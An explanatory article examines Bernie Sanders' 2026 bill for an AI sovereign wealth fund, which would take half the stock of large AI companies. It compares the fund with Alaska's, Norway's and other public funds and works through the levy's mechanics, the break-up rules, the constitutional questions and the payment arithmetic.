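# Bernie Sanders' AI wealth fund bill compared with Alaska's Permanent Fund, Norway's oil fund and other public funds

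## What sovereign wealth funds and citizen payments are

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825). The bill would require large AI companies to give half of their stock to a federally owned fund. Each year Congress could spend about 5 percent of the fund's value on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care, education and housing.

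Bernie Sanders's Senate office wrote in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026) that the idea "is not a new concept", pointing to funds "from Norway to Alaska". In a newspaper op-ed quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Sanders said that Alaska's fund sends money to residents every year and that Norway's kept the country's oil wealth from going only to a few oil executives. Whether the AI fund follows either of them depends on which features one compares, because the name "sovereign wealth fund" covers institutions that have little in common.

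### What counts as a sovereign wealth fund

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of financial assets, such as shares, bonds and stakes in property, that a government owns and invests for public purposes. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a government entity with professional investors on its staff and laws that set how money enters the fund, and when and for what purposes it may be withdrawn.

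Governments set these funds up for several reasons. One is to save a temporary income. Oil runs out, and a government that sells its oil and spends the proceeds ends up with neither, so Alaska and Norway put part of the money into assets that can go on earning. Another is to steady a budget that depends on a volatile price, by saving in good years and withdrawing in bad ones; Chile has a fund for this. Kaznacheev (2026), in *From Oil Wells to Citizens’ Wealth*, calls this type "a government piggy bank" and considers it by far the most common. Other funds pay for a named service or obligation. Australia's Future Fund exists to cover pensions that the government has promised but not yet funded, and the Texas school fund, by the count in the Senate bill's findings, distributed nearly $5 billion to schools for the 2026–27 school year. (Those findings cite Texas and Alaska as precedents. They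 do not mention Norway.)

The International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds' *Santiago Principles* (2008) gives a stricter definition, in a voluntary code that 26 countries with such funds agreed on. Under the code, a sovereign wealth fund must belong to a government, pursue financial objectives and hold at least some foreign assets. The code excludes funds that invest only at home and assets that a government manages for the benefit of individuals, so a fund made up of shares in American AI companies would probably not qualify. This matters little, because the countries wrote the code largely to reassure others that foreign governments were buying their companies for financial reasons, and a purely domestic fund raises no such worry. Most people who count these funds use the looser definition.

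### How many exist, and how few pay people

IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) lists 109 funds with combined assets of $15.1 trillion as of April 2026, up from 104 funds and $13.2 trillion in its 2024 edition. Nearly half of the 109 funds date from 2010 or later. The *2026 Annual Report* (2026) from Global SWF, a firm that tracks state-owned investors, reports that the total passed $15 trillion for the first time.

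These totals are approximate because five of the fifteen largest funds publish no official figure for their assets, and estimates for those five make up close to 38 percent of the total. The list also mixes funds that hold a portfolio of investments, such as Norway's, with state holding companies, such as Singapore's Temasek, whose reported size can include all the assets of the airlines, banks and utilities they control. IE University warns that the two types are not directly comparable.

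The ten largest sovereign wealth funds hold about three-quarters of the money in all such funds. Norway's is the biggest at $2.1 trillion, roughly 24 times the size of Alaska's $88 billion fund. Sanders's office estimates that the AI fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, which is more than three times the size of Norway's fund and nearly half the total held by all existing funds.

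Almost no sovereign wealth funds send money to individuals. Cummine (2012), in *Overcoming Dividend Skepticism*, found that more than 60 countries had a sovereign wealth fund but only Alaska's distributed profits directly to citizens. In 2026, Kaznacheev, who wants other places to adopt the Alaskan system, writes that "almost no one has copied it". Alaska paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025 and set the 2026 payment at $1,200.

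Mongolia comes close to being a second case. According to the Government of Mongolia's *MNT 131 billion Allocated to Citizens’ Individual Savings Accounts* (2025), state-linked mining companies paid 495.6 billion tögrög into a national savings fund in 2024, and the government credited the money to accounts for about 3.57 million citizens. That is about 139,000 tögrög each, or roughly $40. But the government intends the balance for health, education and housing, so account holders do not receive cash to spend as they like.

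The more than a hundred funds Sanders cites are precedent for a government owning investments. The only long-running example of regular cash payments to everyone covers a single state, Alaska.

### Principal, draws, fiscal rules and two kinds of dividend

A made-up example helps explain a few terms common to all these funds. A small state has 100,000 residents and has deposited $100 million in a fund.

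That $100 million is the *principal*, the part the state means to keep and invest. Suppose in one year the fund collects $3 million in interest, rent and payments from companies, and makes another $3 million by selling shares for more than it paid. If the law allows the state to spend only the fund's earnings, it can spend that $6 million and must leave the principal invested. If prices rose by 2 percent that year, the state would have to leave $2 million of the earnings in the fund for the principal to keep its buying power. Alaska's constitution bars the state from spending its fund's principal.

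Earnings vary from year to year and depend partly on when the managers choose to sell. A *percent-of-market-value draw* avoids this by letting the government spend a fixed percentage of the fund's average value over several years. If the fund was worth $90, $95, $100, $105 and $110 million at the end of five successive years, the average is $100 million, and a 5 percent draw gives the government $5 million. If the fund earned only $2 million in the latest year, the government still gets $5 million, and the other $3 million comes from cash the fund already holds or from selling assets. Over the long run, the fund keeps its value only if its returns after inflation average at least 5 percent.

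A longer averaging period makes the annual draw steadier. Suppose a fund with a 5 percent draw is worth $100 million for four years and $50 million in the fifth. The five-year average is $90 million, so the draw falls from $5 million to $4.5 million. If only the fifth year is averaged, the draw falls to $2.5 million. Alaska, which adopted a draw of about 5 percent in 2018, averages over several years. The Sanders bill uses the same percentage but averages the month-end values of a single year, so the sum available would follow AI share prices much more closely.

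A *fiscal rule* is a standing limit on how much of a fund the government may spend in its budget. Suppose a state plans to spend $54 million, expects $50 million in taxes and wants to cover the gap from a $100 million fund. If the rule caps withdrawals at 3 percent of the fund, the state can withdraw $3 million, and the legislature has to cover the remaining $1 million by raising taxes or cutting planned spending. Norway limits its spending of oil money with a similar rule. A percentage draw can also limit spending, provided the legislature treats it as a ceiling.

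"Dividend" is the most confusing term because it can refer to two different payments. A *company dividend* is cash that a company pays to its shareholders. A *citizen payment* is cash that a government pays in equal amounts to every eligible resident or citizen, and Alaska calls its citizen payment a dividend. If a public fund owns 5 million shares in a company and the company's board declares a dividend of 40 cents a share, the fund receives $2 million in company dividends. If the legislature then votes to divide $1 million equally among 100,000 residents, each receives a citizen payment of $10. The board and the legislature decide separately, and neither payment requires the other. The legislature could fund citizen payments by selling some of the fund's shares even if the company paid no dividends, or it could spend all the company dividends on schools.

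This mix-up has already affected accounts of the bill. Sanders's office refers to "a 5% annual dividend from this fund", but *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) reported it as a 5 percent dividend from the AI companies. That would be surprising, since the article also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. The 5 percent in the bill is a draw on the fund's market value. It sets how much Congress may spend, but not how much cash the companies will pay in.

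### Three ways to fill a fund

Most of the famous funds began with the sale of a resource the state already owned. Companies pay Alaska for the right to extract its oil, and the state must put at least 25 percent of its royalties and similar mineral income into the fund. The deposit makes the state no richer, since it has only exchanged oil in the ground for shares and bonds. Selling a state-owned company and investing the proceeds works much the same way.

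A government without oil can *save tax revenue or a budget surplus*. Ireland did this after its finances recovered from the financial crisis, and set up two new funds in 2024. IE University finds that strategic investment funds, which make up about four-fifths of the European Union's sovereign funds, all rely on non-commodity sources: surpluses, postal savings, existing state holdings and EU recovery money. It considers them more fragile than the Gulf funds because no permanent stream of resource income refills them. Taxpayers go without the services or tax cuts that the same money would have funded.

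The remaining method is to *take shares in private companies*. The government can buy them, as federal agencies have done under the Trump administration. Schena counts 30 such deals worth $27 billion since January 2025, including stakes in Intel and U.S. Steel. The government can also press owners for a stake. Mongolia Weekly's *Will Mongolia's Bold Plan to Reallocate Mineral Wealth Transform Lives for All?* describes that government's plan to acquire between 34 and 50 percent of strategic private mines. Or the government can impose a *share levy*, a tax that a company pays in its own shares instead of cash. Sanders has chosen the levy, telling reporters, "We're not buying it. We're getting it," on a call covered by Munis.

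Unlike Alaska's and Norway's funds, the AI fund would be financed with shares that the government compels private companies to issue. The Santiago code does not list such shares among the usual sources of money for sovereign wealth funds, which it gives as trade surpluses, foreign-currency operations, privatisations, budget surpluses and commodity exports.

Sanders argues that AI is a kind of public resource too. According to the bill's findings, its economic value comes from "humanity's collective intelligence", meaning the books, songs, code and conversations on which companies trained their models, so the public should share in the wealth. Kaznacheev, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, rejects the comparison, though he is enthusiastic about Alaska's example. He argues that AI is not fixed in one place or extracted from a finite common stock, and that private investment creates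 most of its value. He concludes that its profits are not economic rent, the surplus a resource yields beyond what it takes to bring it into use.

That last step seems too quick. By his own definition, an AI company with few competitors could earn a large surplus over its costs, and some of that would be rent wherever the company was located. His point about ownership is harder to answer. Alaska owned its oil before the companies drilled for it, but no American government owns the books and code in a training set. If the companies owe someone for that material, the obvious claimants are the people who wrote it. Congress can still tax AI companies, because a legislature can tax things it does not own. But this makes the bill, which is drafted as an excise tax, a tax supported by a moral argument, whereas Alaska was charging for its own property.

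### Five questions for comparing funds

Two funds can have the same name and even the same 5 percent draw but differ in nearly everything that affects their intended beneficiaries. Five questions help show how funds differ.

1. **Where do the assets come from?** The answer identifies who gave something up: a state that sold its oil, taxpayers who went without, or shareholders who now own a smaller part of their company.

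2. **What does the fund hold?** Alaska's managers spread its money over shares, bonds, property and private companies in many countries, precisely so that the fund would not depend on oil again. The AI fund would start out holding shares in AI companies and nothing else, and one bad decade for that industry would hit all of it.

3. **Where does its spendable cash come from?** A rising share price adds to a fund's value without putting any money in its account. The cash has to arrive as interest, rent or company dividends, or from selling something.

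4. **Who controls it?** Someone chooses the investments, and someone casts the votes that come with the shares. The Santiago code asks for managers who work independently of politicians and aim for the best financial return at a given risk, with any other aims set out in public. Under the Sanders bill a seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares, and it would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability alongside financial solvency.

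5. **Who decides the payment?** A formula in law can fix it, or a legislature can settle it afresh each year. Since 2018 Alaska's legislature has divided the annual draw between government services and the citizen payment, a change that Kaznacheev regards as a departure from the founding idea. In Washington the decisive step would be an *appropriation*, a vote by Congress that releases money. The Sanders bill authorises spending from the fund, but a later Congress could decline to appropriate a dollar of it, or could spend the whole amount on services and send out no payments at all.

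## How the Sanders bill would take half the stock of AI companies

The bill's mechanism comes from *Sharing the Algorithm*, a 2025 article by the tax law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, which proposed that AI companies pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. The professors left the rate to politicians but did not want the government to end up with a controlling stake. Sanders set the rate at 50 percent and drafted the tax as an excise, meaning a tax on an activity or product rather than on income. He also added rules the professors had not proposed, and a few of these could change the industry as much as the 50 percent rate would.

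### Which companies would pay

The U.S. Senate text applies the levy to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from four kinds of business:

- **AI data centres.** These include any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. They also include any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.
- **AI computing hardware.** This means chips, and the computers, networking equipment and storage systems that contain them, if they will go into an AI data centre or help to train or run models at scale.
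- **AI services.** This means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion calculations). The Treasury would adjust the figure each year as training methods improve.
- **Advanced robotics.** This means researching or making machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial work with at least some independence from human control.

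The $200 million threshold is based on revenue, so the bill also covers companies that exceed it but lose money. Companies under common ownership must add their receipts together, so a firm can't get below the threshold by splitting into small subsidiaries.

Sanders mostly talks about OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, but the first two would supply only a small part of the fund. Both had announced stock market listings for autumn 2026 at around a trillion dollars each, according to Bearer-Friend and Polcz in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. Half of the two companies' stock would be worth about $1 trillion, and Sanders's office expects a fund of $7 trillion. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers and the owners of large data centres. Nvidia clearly sells AI computing hardware. Under the bill's wording, Dell, which sells servers, and Cisco, which sells networking equipment,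 would also count as AI hardware sellers if enough of their sales go to AI data centres.

The threshold is low enough that a hardware company with $50 billion in sales would qualify once $200 million of them, or 0.4 percent, went to AI. The professors had suggested that suppliers such as chipmakers should owe the levy only if AI companies provided more than a set proportion of their revenue. The second test for data centres does not require any AI, so a big liquid-cooled site used only for weather forecasting would count. The levy also covers businesses "engaged in activities related to" the four categories, which could include firms that build data centres or rent them out. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* calls the scheme "government control of computation". R Street is a free-market think tank that opposes the bill, but this is a fair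 description of the coverage clause.

The definition does not exclude foreign companies either. On its own, it would cover TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes Nvidia's chips. Sanders presumably does not intend this, because the bill has rules to stop American companies from escaping the tax by moving abroad. Those rules would be unnecessary if the tax already applied to foreign companies.

Businesses that buy more than about $25 million of these products in a year would have to report who sold them, to help the tax authorities find everyone who owes the levy.

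### The levy on a company with 100 shares

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The bill requires it to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold 50 percent of the total afterwards, which means 100 new shares, for a total of 200. If it issued only 50, the Treasury would hold a third. The Treasury then transfers the shares to the fund.

The company has the same staff, machines and cash as before, so it is still worth about $1 billion. But there are now 200 shares, so each is worth $5 million. The original owners still have their 100 shares, which used to be 100 percent of the company and are now 50 percent. This fall in existing shareholders' percentage when a company issues new shares to someone else is called *dilution*. The value of an investor's 10 shares falls from $100 million to $50 million.

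The company cannot pay in cash or hand over existing shares bought on the market instead. It must issue the new shares even if its charter limits how many it can issue or requires shareholder approval.

The Treasury receives new shares in the same mix of classes as the existing ones. This matters at technology companies where the founders own a special class of stock with extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founders hold 20 that carry ten votes each, and the other 80 carry one vote each, so the founders have 200 of the 280 votes, or 71 percent. After the levy, the fund owns 80 new one-vote shares and 20 new ten-vote shares. The total rises to 560 votes, of which the fund has half and the founders have 36 percent.

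### Why the tax is only partly "one-time"

Sanders describes the levy as a one-time tax, but after the first transfer of stock, the company must give the fund one new share for every share it issues to anyone else. This keeps the fund's stake at 50 percent.

The matching rule also makes raising money expensive. Suppose the company, now with 200 shares worth $5 million each, wants $200 million from a new investor to build a data centre. Without the rule, it would sell her 40 shares at $5 million each, and nobody else would lose anything because the company would gain $200 million in cash. With the rule, the fund gets a free share for every share she buys, so she will pay only $4 million per share. She gets 50 shares, the fund gets another 50, and the company is worth $1.2 billion divided into 300 shares.

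| | Shares | Price per share | Original owners' stake | Fund's stake | New investor's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levy | 100 | $10m | $1,000m | – | – |
| After the levy | 200 | $5m | $500m | $500m | – |
| Raising $200m without matching | 240 | $5m | $500m | $500m | $200m |
| Raising $200m with matching | 300 | $4m | $400m | $600m | $200m |

The original owners have lost $100 million and the fund has gained it. In general, for every $2 of new money the company raises by selling shares, $1 of value moves from the existing private owners to the fund. The owners break even only if the company turns the $200 million into something worth $400 million. If the company used the money to build a data centre worth $300 million, it would gain value but the original owners would still lose money.

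Companies would look for other sources of money. Borrowing or spending existing profits creates no shares, so neither triggers the matching rule. But a young AI company has little profit to spend, and borrowing heavily makes it more likely to go bankrupt if sales disappoint.

Staff pay raises the same problem, because AI companies pay many employees partly in stock, and each share that goes to an employee would require another for the fund. This would apply even to stock options the company promised before the bill became law, if the employee used them to buy shares afterwards.

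Bearer-Friend and Polcz argued for a one-time tax because an annual one, even at a low rate, would eventually give the government control. In a mostly sympathetic review, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah (2026), another tax law professor, also warns that collecting shares every year could dilute private owners completely. The matching rule avoids this because it never raises the fund's stake above half. But it taxes new investment, which a true one-time levy on existing companies would not.

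A start-up that owes nothing at $199 million in AI revenue would owe half its stock at $201 million. Investors in small AI companies would know this beforehand, and would have to value the most successful outcomes at about half of what they would otherwise be worth. Some founders might prefer to keep their AI revenue below the threshold.

### Buybacks, penalties and moving abroad

A company might try to reduce the number of shares it owes by buying back some of its stock before the levy, but the bill counts the repurchased shares anyway. If our company bought back 20 of its 100 shares, it would still owe 100 new ones, and the fund would own 100 of 180 shares, or 56 percent. The bill sets no start date for counting buybacks, so it is unclear what happens to a company that has been repurchasing stock for years.

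Buybacks after the levy have a similar effect. If the company buys 20 shares from its private owners and the fund sells none, the fund again holds a majority, with 100 out of 180 shares. The company also cannot avoid the matching rule by giving the repurchased shares to its staff, because the bill treats stock delivered to employees as newly issued.

A company that pays too little faces a penalty based on a rate of 60 percent instead of 50. For the company with 100 shares, a 60 percent stake means 150 new shares out of 250. If it had handed over only 80 of the 100 shares it owed, it would owe another 70. Read literally, the bill adds this penalty to the 20 shares still unpaid, which would take the fund to 63 percent, but the drafters probably meant 60. A company that doesn't file a tax return also faces a flat $1 million penalty. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important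 AI activity,’ payable in equity*, reports this as the penalty for not paying the levy, which would be trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars, but the much larger 60 percent penalty is the one that applies to underpayment.

Moving its headquarters to Ireland would not help an AI company much in avoiding the bill. If a foreign company acquires an American AI company, the bill treats the foreign company as American when the American company's former shareholders own more than half of it. The same applies when the foreign company's managers mostly work in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income is there. Companies that do substantial business in their new home country are exempt. The rules don't cover companies founded in London or Toronto from the start, and the matching rule gives founders a reason to start there.

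### Separating AI from everything else

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, his op-ed announcing the plan, Sanders admitted that it is "complicated" for the government to own a large part of a company that only partly works on AI. His solution is to have the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, require every covered company to separate its AI business from its other operations within 90 days. The levy would then apply only to the AI company.

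It would not be enough to put the AI business in a subsidiary. After the separation, the AI company may not:

- run any other kind of business
- own shares in other businesses or lend them money
- belong to an entity that runs another kind of business
- share a director or senior officer with a company outside AI
- take part in a joint venture with one.

Alphabet, which owns Google, would have to move its Gemini models, AI chip design and data centres into a new company that it did not own, most likely by giving the new company's shares to Alphabet's shareholders. Google Search, YouTube and Gmail run in the same data centres. They could stay with Alphabet, but they would have to rent computers from the new company and buy access to Gemini from it. Search might itself count as an AI business, however, because it shows users Gemini's answers and the bill treats "distributing" a large model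 as an AI service. In that case Search would also move to the new company, and the government would receive half of Google's advertising business along with half of Gemini.

Microsoft has the same difficulty with its cloud data centres, which run Office and Xbox services as well as AI. It would also have to give up its stake in OpenAI, because a company that sells Windows could not own part of an AI company.

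The ownership rule may be even broader than that. Pension funds and asset managers are among the largest shareholders of every big American company, but they are entities that run another kind of business, so a literal reading of the rule would bar them from owning AI shares. Sanders surely does not want this. Limiting the rule to owners that control the company would fix the problem, but the bill does not define what it means for an entity to "hold" a company.

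Doing all this in 90 days seems unrealistic, and the bill is unclear about what happens if a company misses the deadline. One clause delays the tax until the separation is complete, but the next imposes it on the separated company at the deadline if that comes first, even though that company may not exist yet. The separation section sets no penalty of its own. A company that wanted to avoid handing over half its stock would probably try to exploit these gaps first.

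### Why Sanders thinks the public is owed a share

Sanders made his case in the op-ed and, on the same day, in a speech to the Senate. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies built their models out of humanity's collective knowledge.
2. They mostly took it without asking or paying.
3. So AI is a public resource.
4. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth.
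5. So the public should own half of the big AI companies.

Sanders quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the models learned from humanity's "collective experience, knowledge". Few people dispute this, but they disagree about whether it justifies public ownership. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post by the libertarian law professor Ilya Somin, points out that houses, cars and refrigerators also depend on knowledge other people built up over centuries. If that were enough to make something public property, the government could take almost anything.

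The argument is weakest at its third step. In the speech, Sanders (*American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026) says companies are building AI *on* a public resource, but the bill's findings make a different claim, that AI itself *is* a public resource. A publisher who prints Shakespeare uses something that belongs to everyone, but that doesn't make the printing press public property. *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, also objects to going from public training data to public ownership of whatever the data helped create.

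The professors have a better version, which does not need the third step. They argue that AI companies owe a debt because they copied particular material from an enormous number of people, much of it ordinary writing, code and video from sites such as Reddit, GitHub and YouTube. Nobody can work out how much each post contributed to a model, and hardly any of the people who wrote them registered a copyright, so paying them one by one is hopeless. Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose compensating the whole public instead. At least one AI company has already compensated a large group for its conduct in stock. The professors mention a settlement with Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, that gave the people who had sued it a 23 percent stake in the company.

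This answers Somin's refrigerator example, since a refrigerator maker uses general knowledge of physics and does not copy millions of people's work. Somin prefers lawsuits, noting that authors and artists are already suing AI companies and that giving stock to the federal government does not specifically help them. But lawsuits mostly help people with valuable copyrights, and someone who spent ten years answering programming questions online is unlikely to win one.

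Even if the debt is real, the bill does not match it very well. Nvidia and Dell did not train their products on anybody's novels, yet they would hand over half of their AI business. The companies took the knowledge of humanity, but the payments would go only to Americans. The argument also gives no reason for the stake to be 50 percent. The professors say that the rate is largely a political question, and they expected a smaller stake than Sanders chose.

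### The objection that AI is not oil

The most common objection to Sanders's comparison with Norway and Alaska is that those governments already owned or controlled their oil. DeHaven (2026) makes this objection in *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders’s Sovereign Wealth Fund*, written for the Cato Institute, and notes that neither government took half the stock of private companies or put political appointees on their boards. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* adds that both funds depend on oil and gas drilling, which Sanders opposes. That is a fair criticism of Sanders, but it has no bearing on whether the fund is a good idea.

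An article from the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, raises a more practical difference. A tax does not make oil in the ground disappear, but AI companies are valuable because people keep investing in them and inventing things, and those people can stop or go elsewhere. A government that takes too much could end up owning half of companies that are worth much less. The article was not about the matching rule, but that rule strengthens the argument because it applies to new investment, which the article warns could stop or move elsewhere.

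Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who defend the bill, acknowledge in a footnote that the most unusual thing about their plan is that the public gets its shares through a tax instead of buying them. They cite sovereign wealth funds, and American public pension funds with $5.3 trillion in assets, to show that governments can own parts of private companies without ending capitalism. The existing funds do show that, but not that a government may acquire the shares for free. For that, the professors rely on the power to tax, which does not depend on prior ownership.

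Another defence of the levy is that it would change less than it seems to. Avi-Yonah describes an argument by the economist Dean Baker that the government is already a kind of partner in every company, because it takes 21 percent of profits through the corporate income tax and lets companies that lose money pay less tax later. Baker would replace the tax with an equivalent share of the stock. His argument supports a stake of about 21 percent in place of the corporate tax, but Sanders wants 50 percent, and AI companies would still pay the tax.

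Some supporters' case does not depend on the comparison with oil. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think the real issue is whether the public gets a say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They note that governments in other rich countries own parts of companies such as Volkswagen and Renault. Avi-Yonah also cares more about control than money, and compares the AI companies to the railways and power companies that American governments began to regulate as public utilities over a century ago. If control is the aim, it does not matter much who owned the training data. The comparison with Norway and Alaska is also irrelevant in that case, since neither set up its fund to run the oil industry.

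The professors write that they would expect less investment, and that public representatives on company boards might delay some projects. They think the harms of AI are worse, and that AI is lucrative enough for investors to accept the tax, but they say any prediction is speculative. They were defending a one-time levy at a rate they had not chosen, and the case is harder to make for 50 percent with a matching rule.

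### Whether the levy is constitutional

Opponents could challenge the levy in court on two grounds. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states according to their population. No court has considered a federal tax like this one, so the law professors' views below are educated guesses.

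Somin makes the first argument on The Volokh Conspiracy. He argues that stock is property, so taking half of it is a taking, just as taking half of your house would be. The Supreme Court once found that New York had taken property merely by requiring a building owner to accept a cable box on the roof. Somin says calling the levy a tax does not help, because the government could then take your house and call it a tax payable in land. He also notes that Sanders openly wants control of the companies, and control is a large part of ownership.

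Somin wrote before the bill came out, and its design partly addresses his objection. Shareholders would keep their shares, but the company would create new ones, making the old ones less valuable, as happens when a government raises taxes on a company's profits. The professors' favourite precedent is a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state put back in Chesapeake Bay for new oysters to grow on. The Court reasoned that shells were ordinary articles of commerce, much like cash.

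Bearer-Friend and Polcz consider the biggest legal hurdle to be whether shares are enough like cash. Under one line of cases, a government demand for something interchangeable, such as money, is a tax, while a demand for a specific thing is a taking. Nvidia shares are interchangeable and have a public price, but shares in a company that is not on the stock market are much harder to value or sell. Shares also raise a problem that the shells in the oyster case did not, because shares carry votes. Sanders wants the shares for that power, and the bill does not let companies pay the same value in cash. Allowing cash would make the levy look much more like a tax, but it would give up the voting power, which is half the bill's purpose.

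The professors also quote three signs of a taking from a law review article by Glogower (2024): the government singles out particular people, demands a particular piece of property, or uses the property for a particular purpose rather than for the general welfare. By the first sign, the bill looks like a tax, since it applies to every company that meets the definition, although few do. By the second, it looks like a taking. The third could support either view, because the money would go to a special fund, but Congress could spend it on almost anything that improves people's lives.

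If the companies won on this point, the government would owe them the market value of the shares, about $7 trillion, which is as much as the fund would be worth.

The second challenge is over whether the levy is an excise or a direct tax. The Constitution lets Congress impose excises as long as the rules are the same in every state. Direct taxes, other than the income taxes exempted by the Sixteenth Amendment, must raise money from each state in proportion to its population. Florida has about 7 percent of the American population, so if the levy were a direct tax, about 7 percent of the revenue would have to come from Florida. Most of the big AI companies are on the West Coast, so the levy could not meet this requirement in practice and would fail.

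Schizer and Calabresi (2025), in *Wealth Taxes Under the Constitution*, argue that a tax on wealth is a direct tax as people understood the term when the Constitution was written. Glogower thinks the courts should return to their long-held narrow reading of "direct tax." *Taxation and the Constitution, Reconsidered* finds that the Supreme Court has generally preferred to call a tax an excise when it could plausibly be either an excise or a direct tax. These articles are about taxes in general, and mostly about taxing the rich, so they show only that serious scholars are on both sides.

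The bill calls itself an excise on "systemically important AI activity", wording that would help lawyers defend it. But the amount owed does not depend on how much AI activity there is. Two companies with the same AI revenue would pay very different amounts if investors valued one at $2 billion and the other at $200 billion. That resembles a property tax. The professors say courts could perhaps classify their own tax as an excise, but that its economic effect is closer to a property tax. The government would have to win on both the taking and the direct tax questions for the bill to survive.

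### Where the bill stands

S. 4825 has little chance of becoming law in its present form. The U.S. Senate record lists only the version that Sanders introduced on 18 June. His office's announcement named no cosponsors and no matching bill in the House. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that he was talking to other senators but had not discussed the bill with the White House. It described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

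A bill that changes the tax code would normally go through the Senate Finance Committee. The Constitution also requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when the members elected in November 2026 take office. If the bill has not passed by then, it lapses and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

The general idea is more popular than the bill. Hoover's article mentions polls in which most American workers supported some kind of public AI fund or payment, though it gives no figures. Those workers may not support a 50 percent levy and the break-up of Google. Some people who share Sanders's goals also have doubts. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) does not oppose taking the stock outright, but raises the concern that a government that profits from AI companies will be lenient with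 them.

The bill's findings list OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI fund or something like it, but none of the proposals it quotes involves giving up half the stock. Musk suggested that the federal government send people cheques, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for income support. Altman went furthest. According to Prospect, he proposed giving 5 percent of OpenAI to a national fund and suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same.

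The Trump administration has been moving in a similar direction. Fortune (2026) reported on talks about companies handing over shares voluntarily, with the returns perhaps going to American households. Vice President JD Vance also wants the government to own stakes in AI companies, but according to the Manhattan Institute, he would have the government buy them. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) describes this as evidence of a bipartisan consensus that the public should own part of AI.

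Bearer-Friend and Polcz like the voluntary deals much less. They think a company that gives shares to the president does so in exchange for something, probably lighter regulation. They expect such shares to carry no voting rights, and they warn that this administration or a later one could cancel the arrangement without anyone else's approval. The company with 100 shares would give the fund 100 new ones under the Sanders bill and about five under Altman's offer.

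## Where the cash for a $1,000 payment would come from

Sanders calculates the payment by taking 5 percent of a $7 trillion fund, or $350 billion, and dividing it among about 340 million people, which gives $1,029 each. The bill would let Congress spend that amount, but the fund would first have to obtain the cash. At the rates AI companies now pay their shareholders, the fund would collect enough for roughly $120 a person.

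### Checking the $7 trillion

Sanders's staff calculated the $1,000 figure, according to WHYY's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*. The announcement from his Senate office does not list the companies behind the $7 trillion or explain the method, so the best available way to check the figure is to work out what would have to be true for the fund to pay it.

A fund that takes half of every AI business would need those businesses to be worth $14 trillion in total to reach $7 trillion. Schneier on Security put Nvidia's value at around $5 trillion in June. Newsday (2026) put Anthropic's at $965 billion, and OpenAI's last funding round valued it at $852 billion. Half of the three companies' combined value is about $3.4 trillion. The other $3.6 trillion would have to come from AI businesses worth $7.2 trillion at companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta.

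Those companies are easily worth that much in total. But the bill takes half of their AI businesses only, and these have no market price because nobody trades them separately. If Sanders's staff counted the whole of Microsoft and Google, the estimate is too high. The estimate also depends on investors valuing the companies just as highly after the levy, the break-ups and the matching rule.

The fund needs $6.8 trillion to pay everyone $1,000, which leaves little room for losses. Nvidia's value had fallen to about $4 trillion by 23 November (Hong, 2026, *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*). The fund's half of the company would have lost $500 billion since June, enough by itself to cut the payment to about $956.

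### What Congress could spend

The U.S. Senate text sets the annual amount at 5 percent of the fund's average market value, minus the fund's running costs, including the Commission's. The Treasury calculates the average from the fund's value on the last day of each month in the fiscal year. Every $3.4 billion of costs would reduce each person's payment by $10.

The federal fiscal year ends on 30 September, and the average includes the fund's value on that day. Congress would therefore have to vote on the money before knowing the amount, or wait until the year was over. Alaska avoids this problem by basing its draw on earlier years. The bill also counts only the months in which the fund held assets. If the shares arrived in July, Congress could spend a full 5 percent after the fund had owned them for three months.

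The Treasury would value private companies using the latest transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and update those valuations at least once a year. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation dates from March. If AI shares crashed in April, the fund could keep valuing a private company at its old price for months, and the 5 percent payout would be too high.

The official U.S. Senate summary says that the fund "will distribute" 5 percent of its value. The bill itself only makes the money "authorized to be appropriated", so the $1,029 depends on a vote in Congress every year. The $1,029 figure is also based on spending all of the money on payments, though the bill reserves no share for them. If Congress spent half on services, each person would get about $515. The bill also doesn't define who counts as part of "the American people", so a later law would have to settle whether children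 or immigrants get the full amount.

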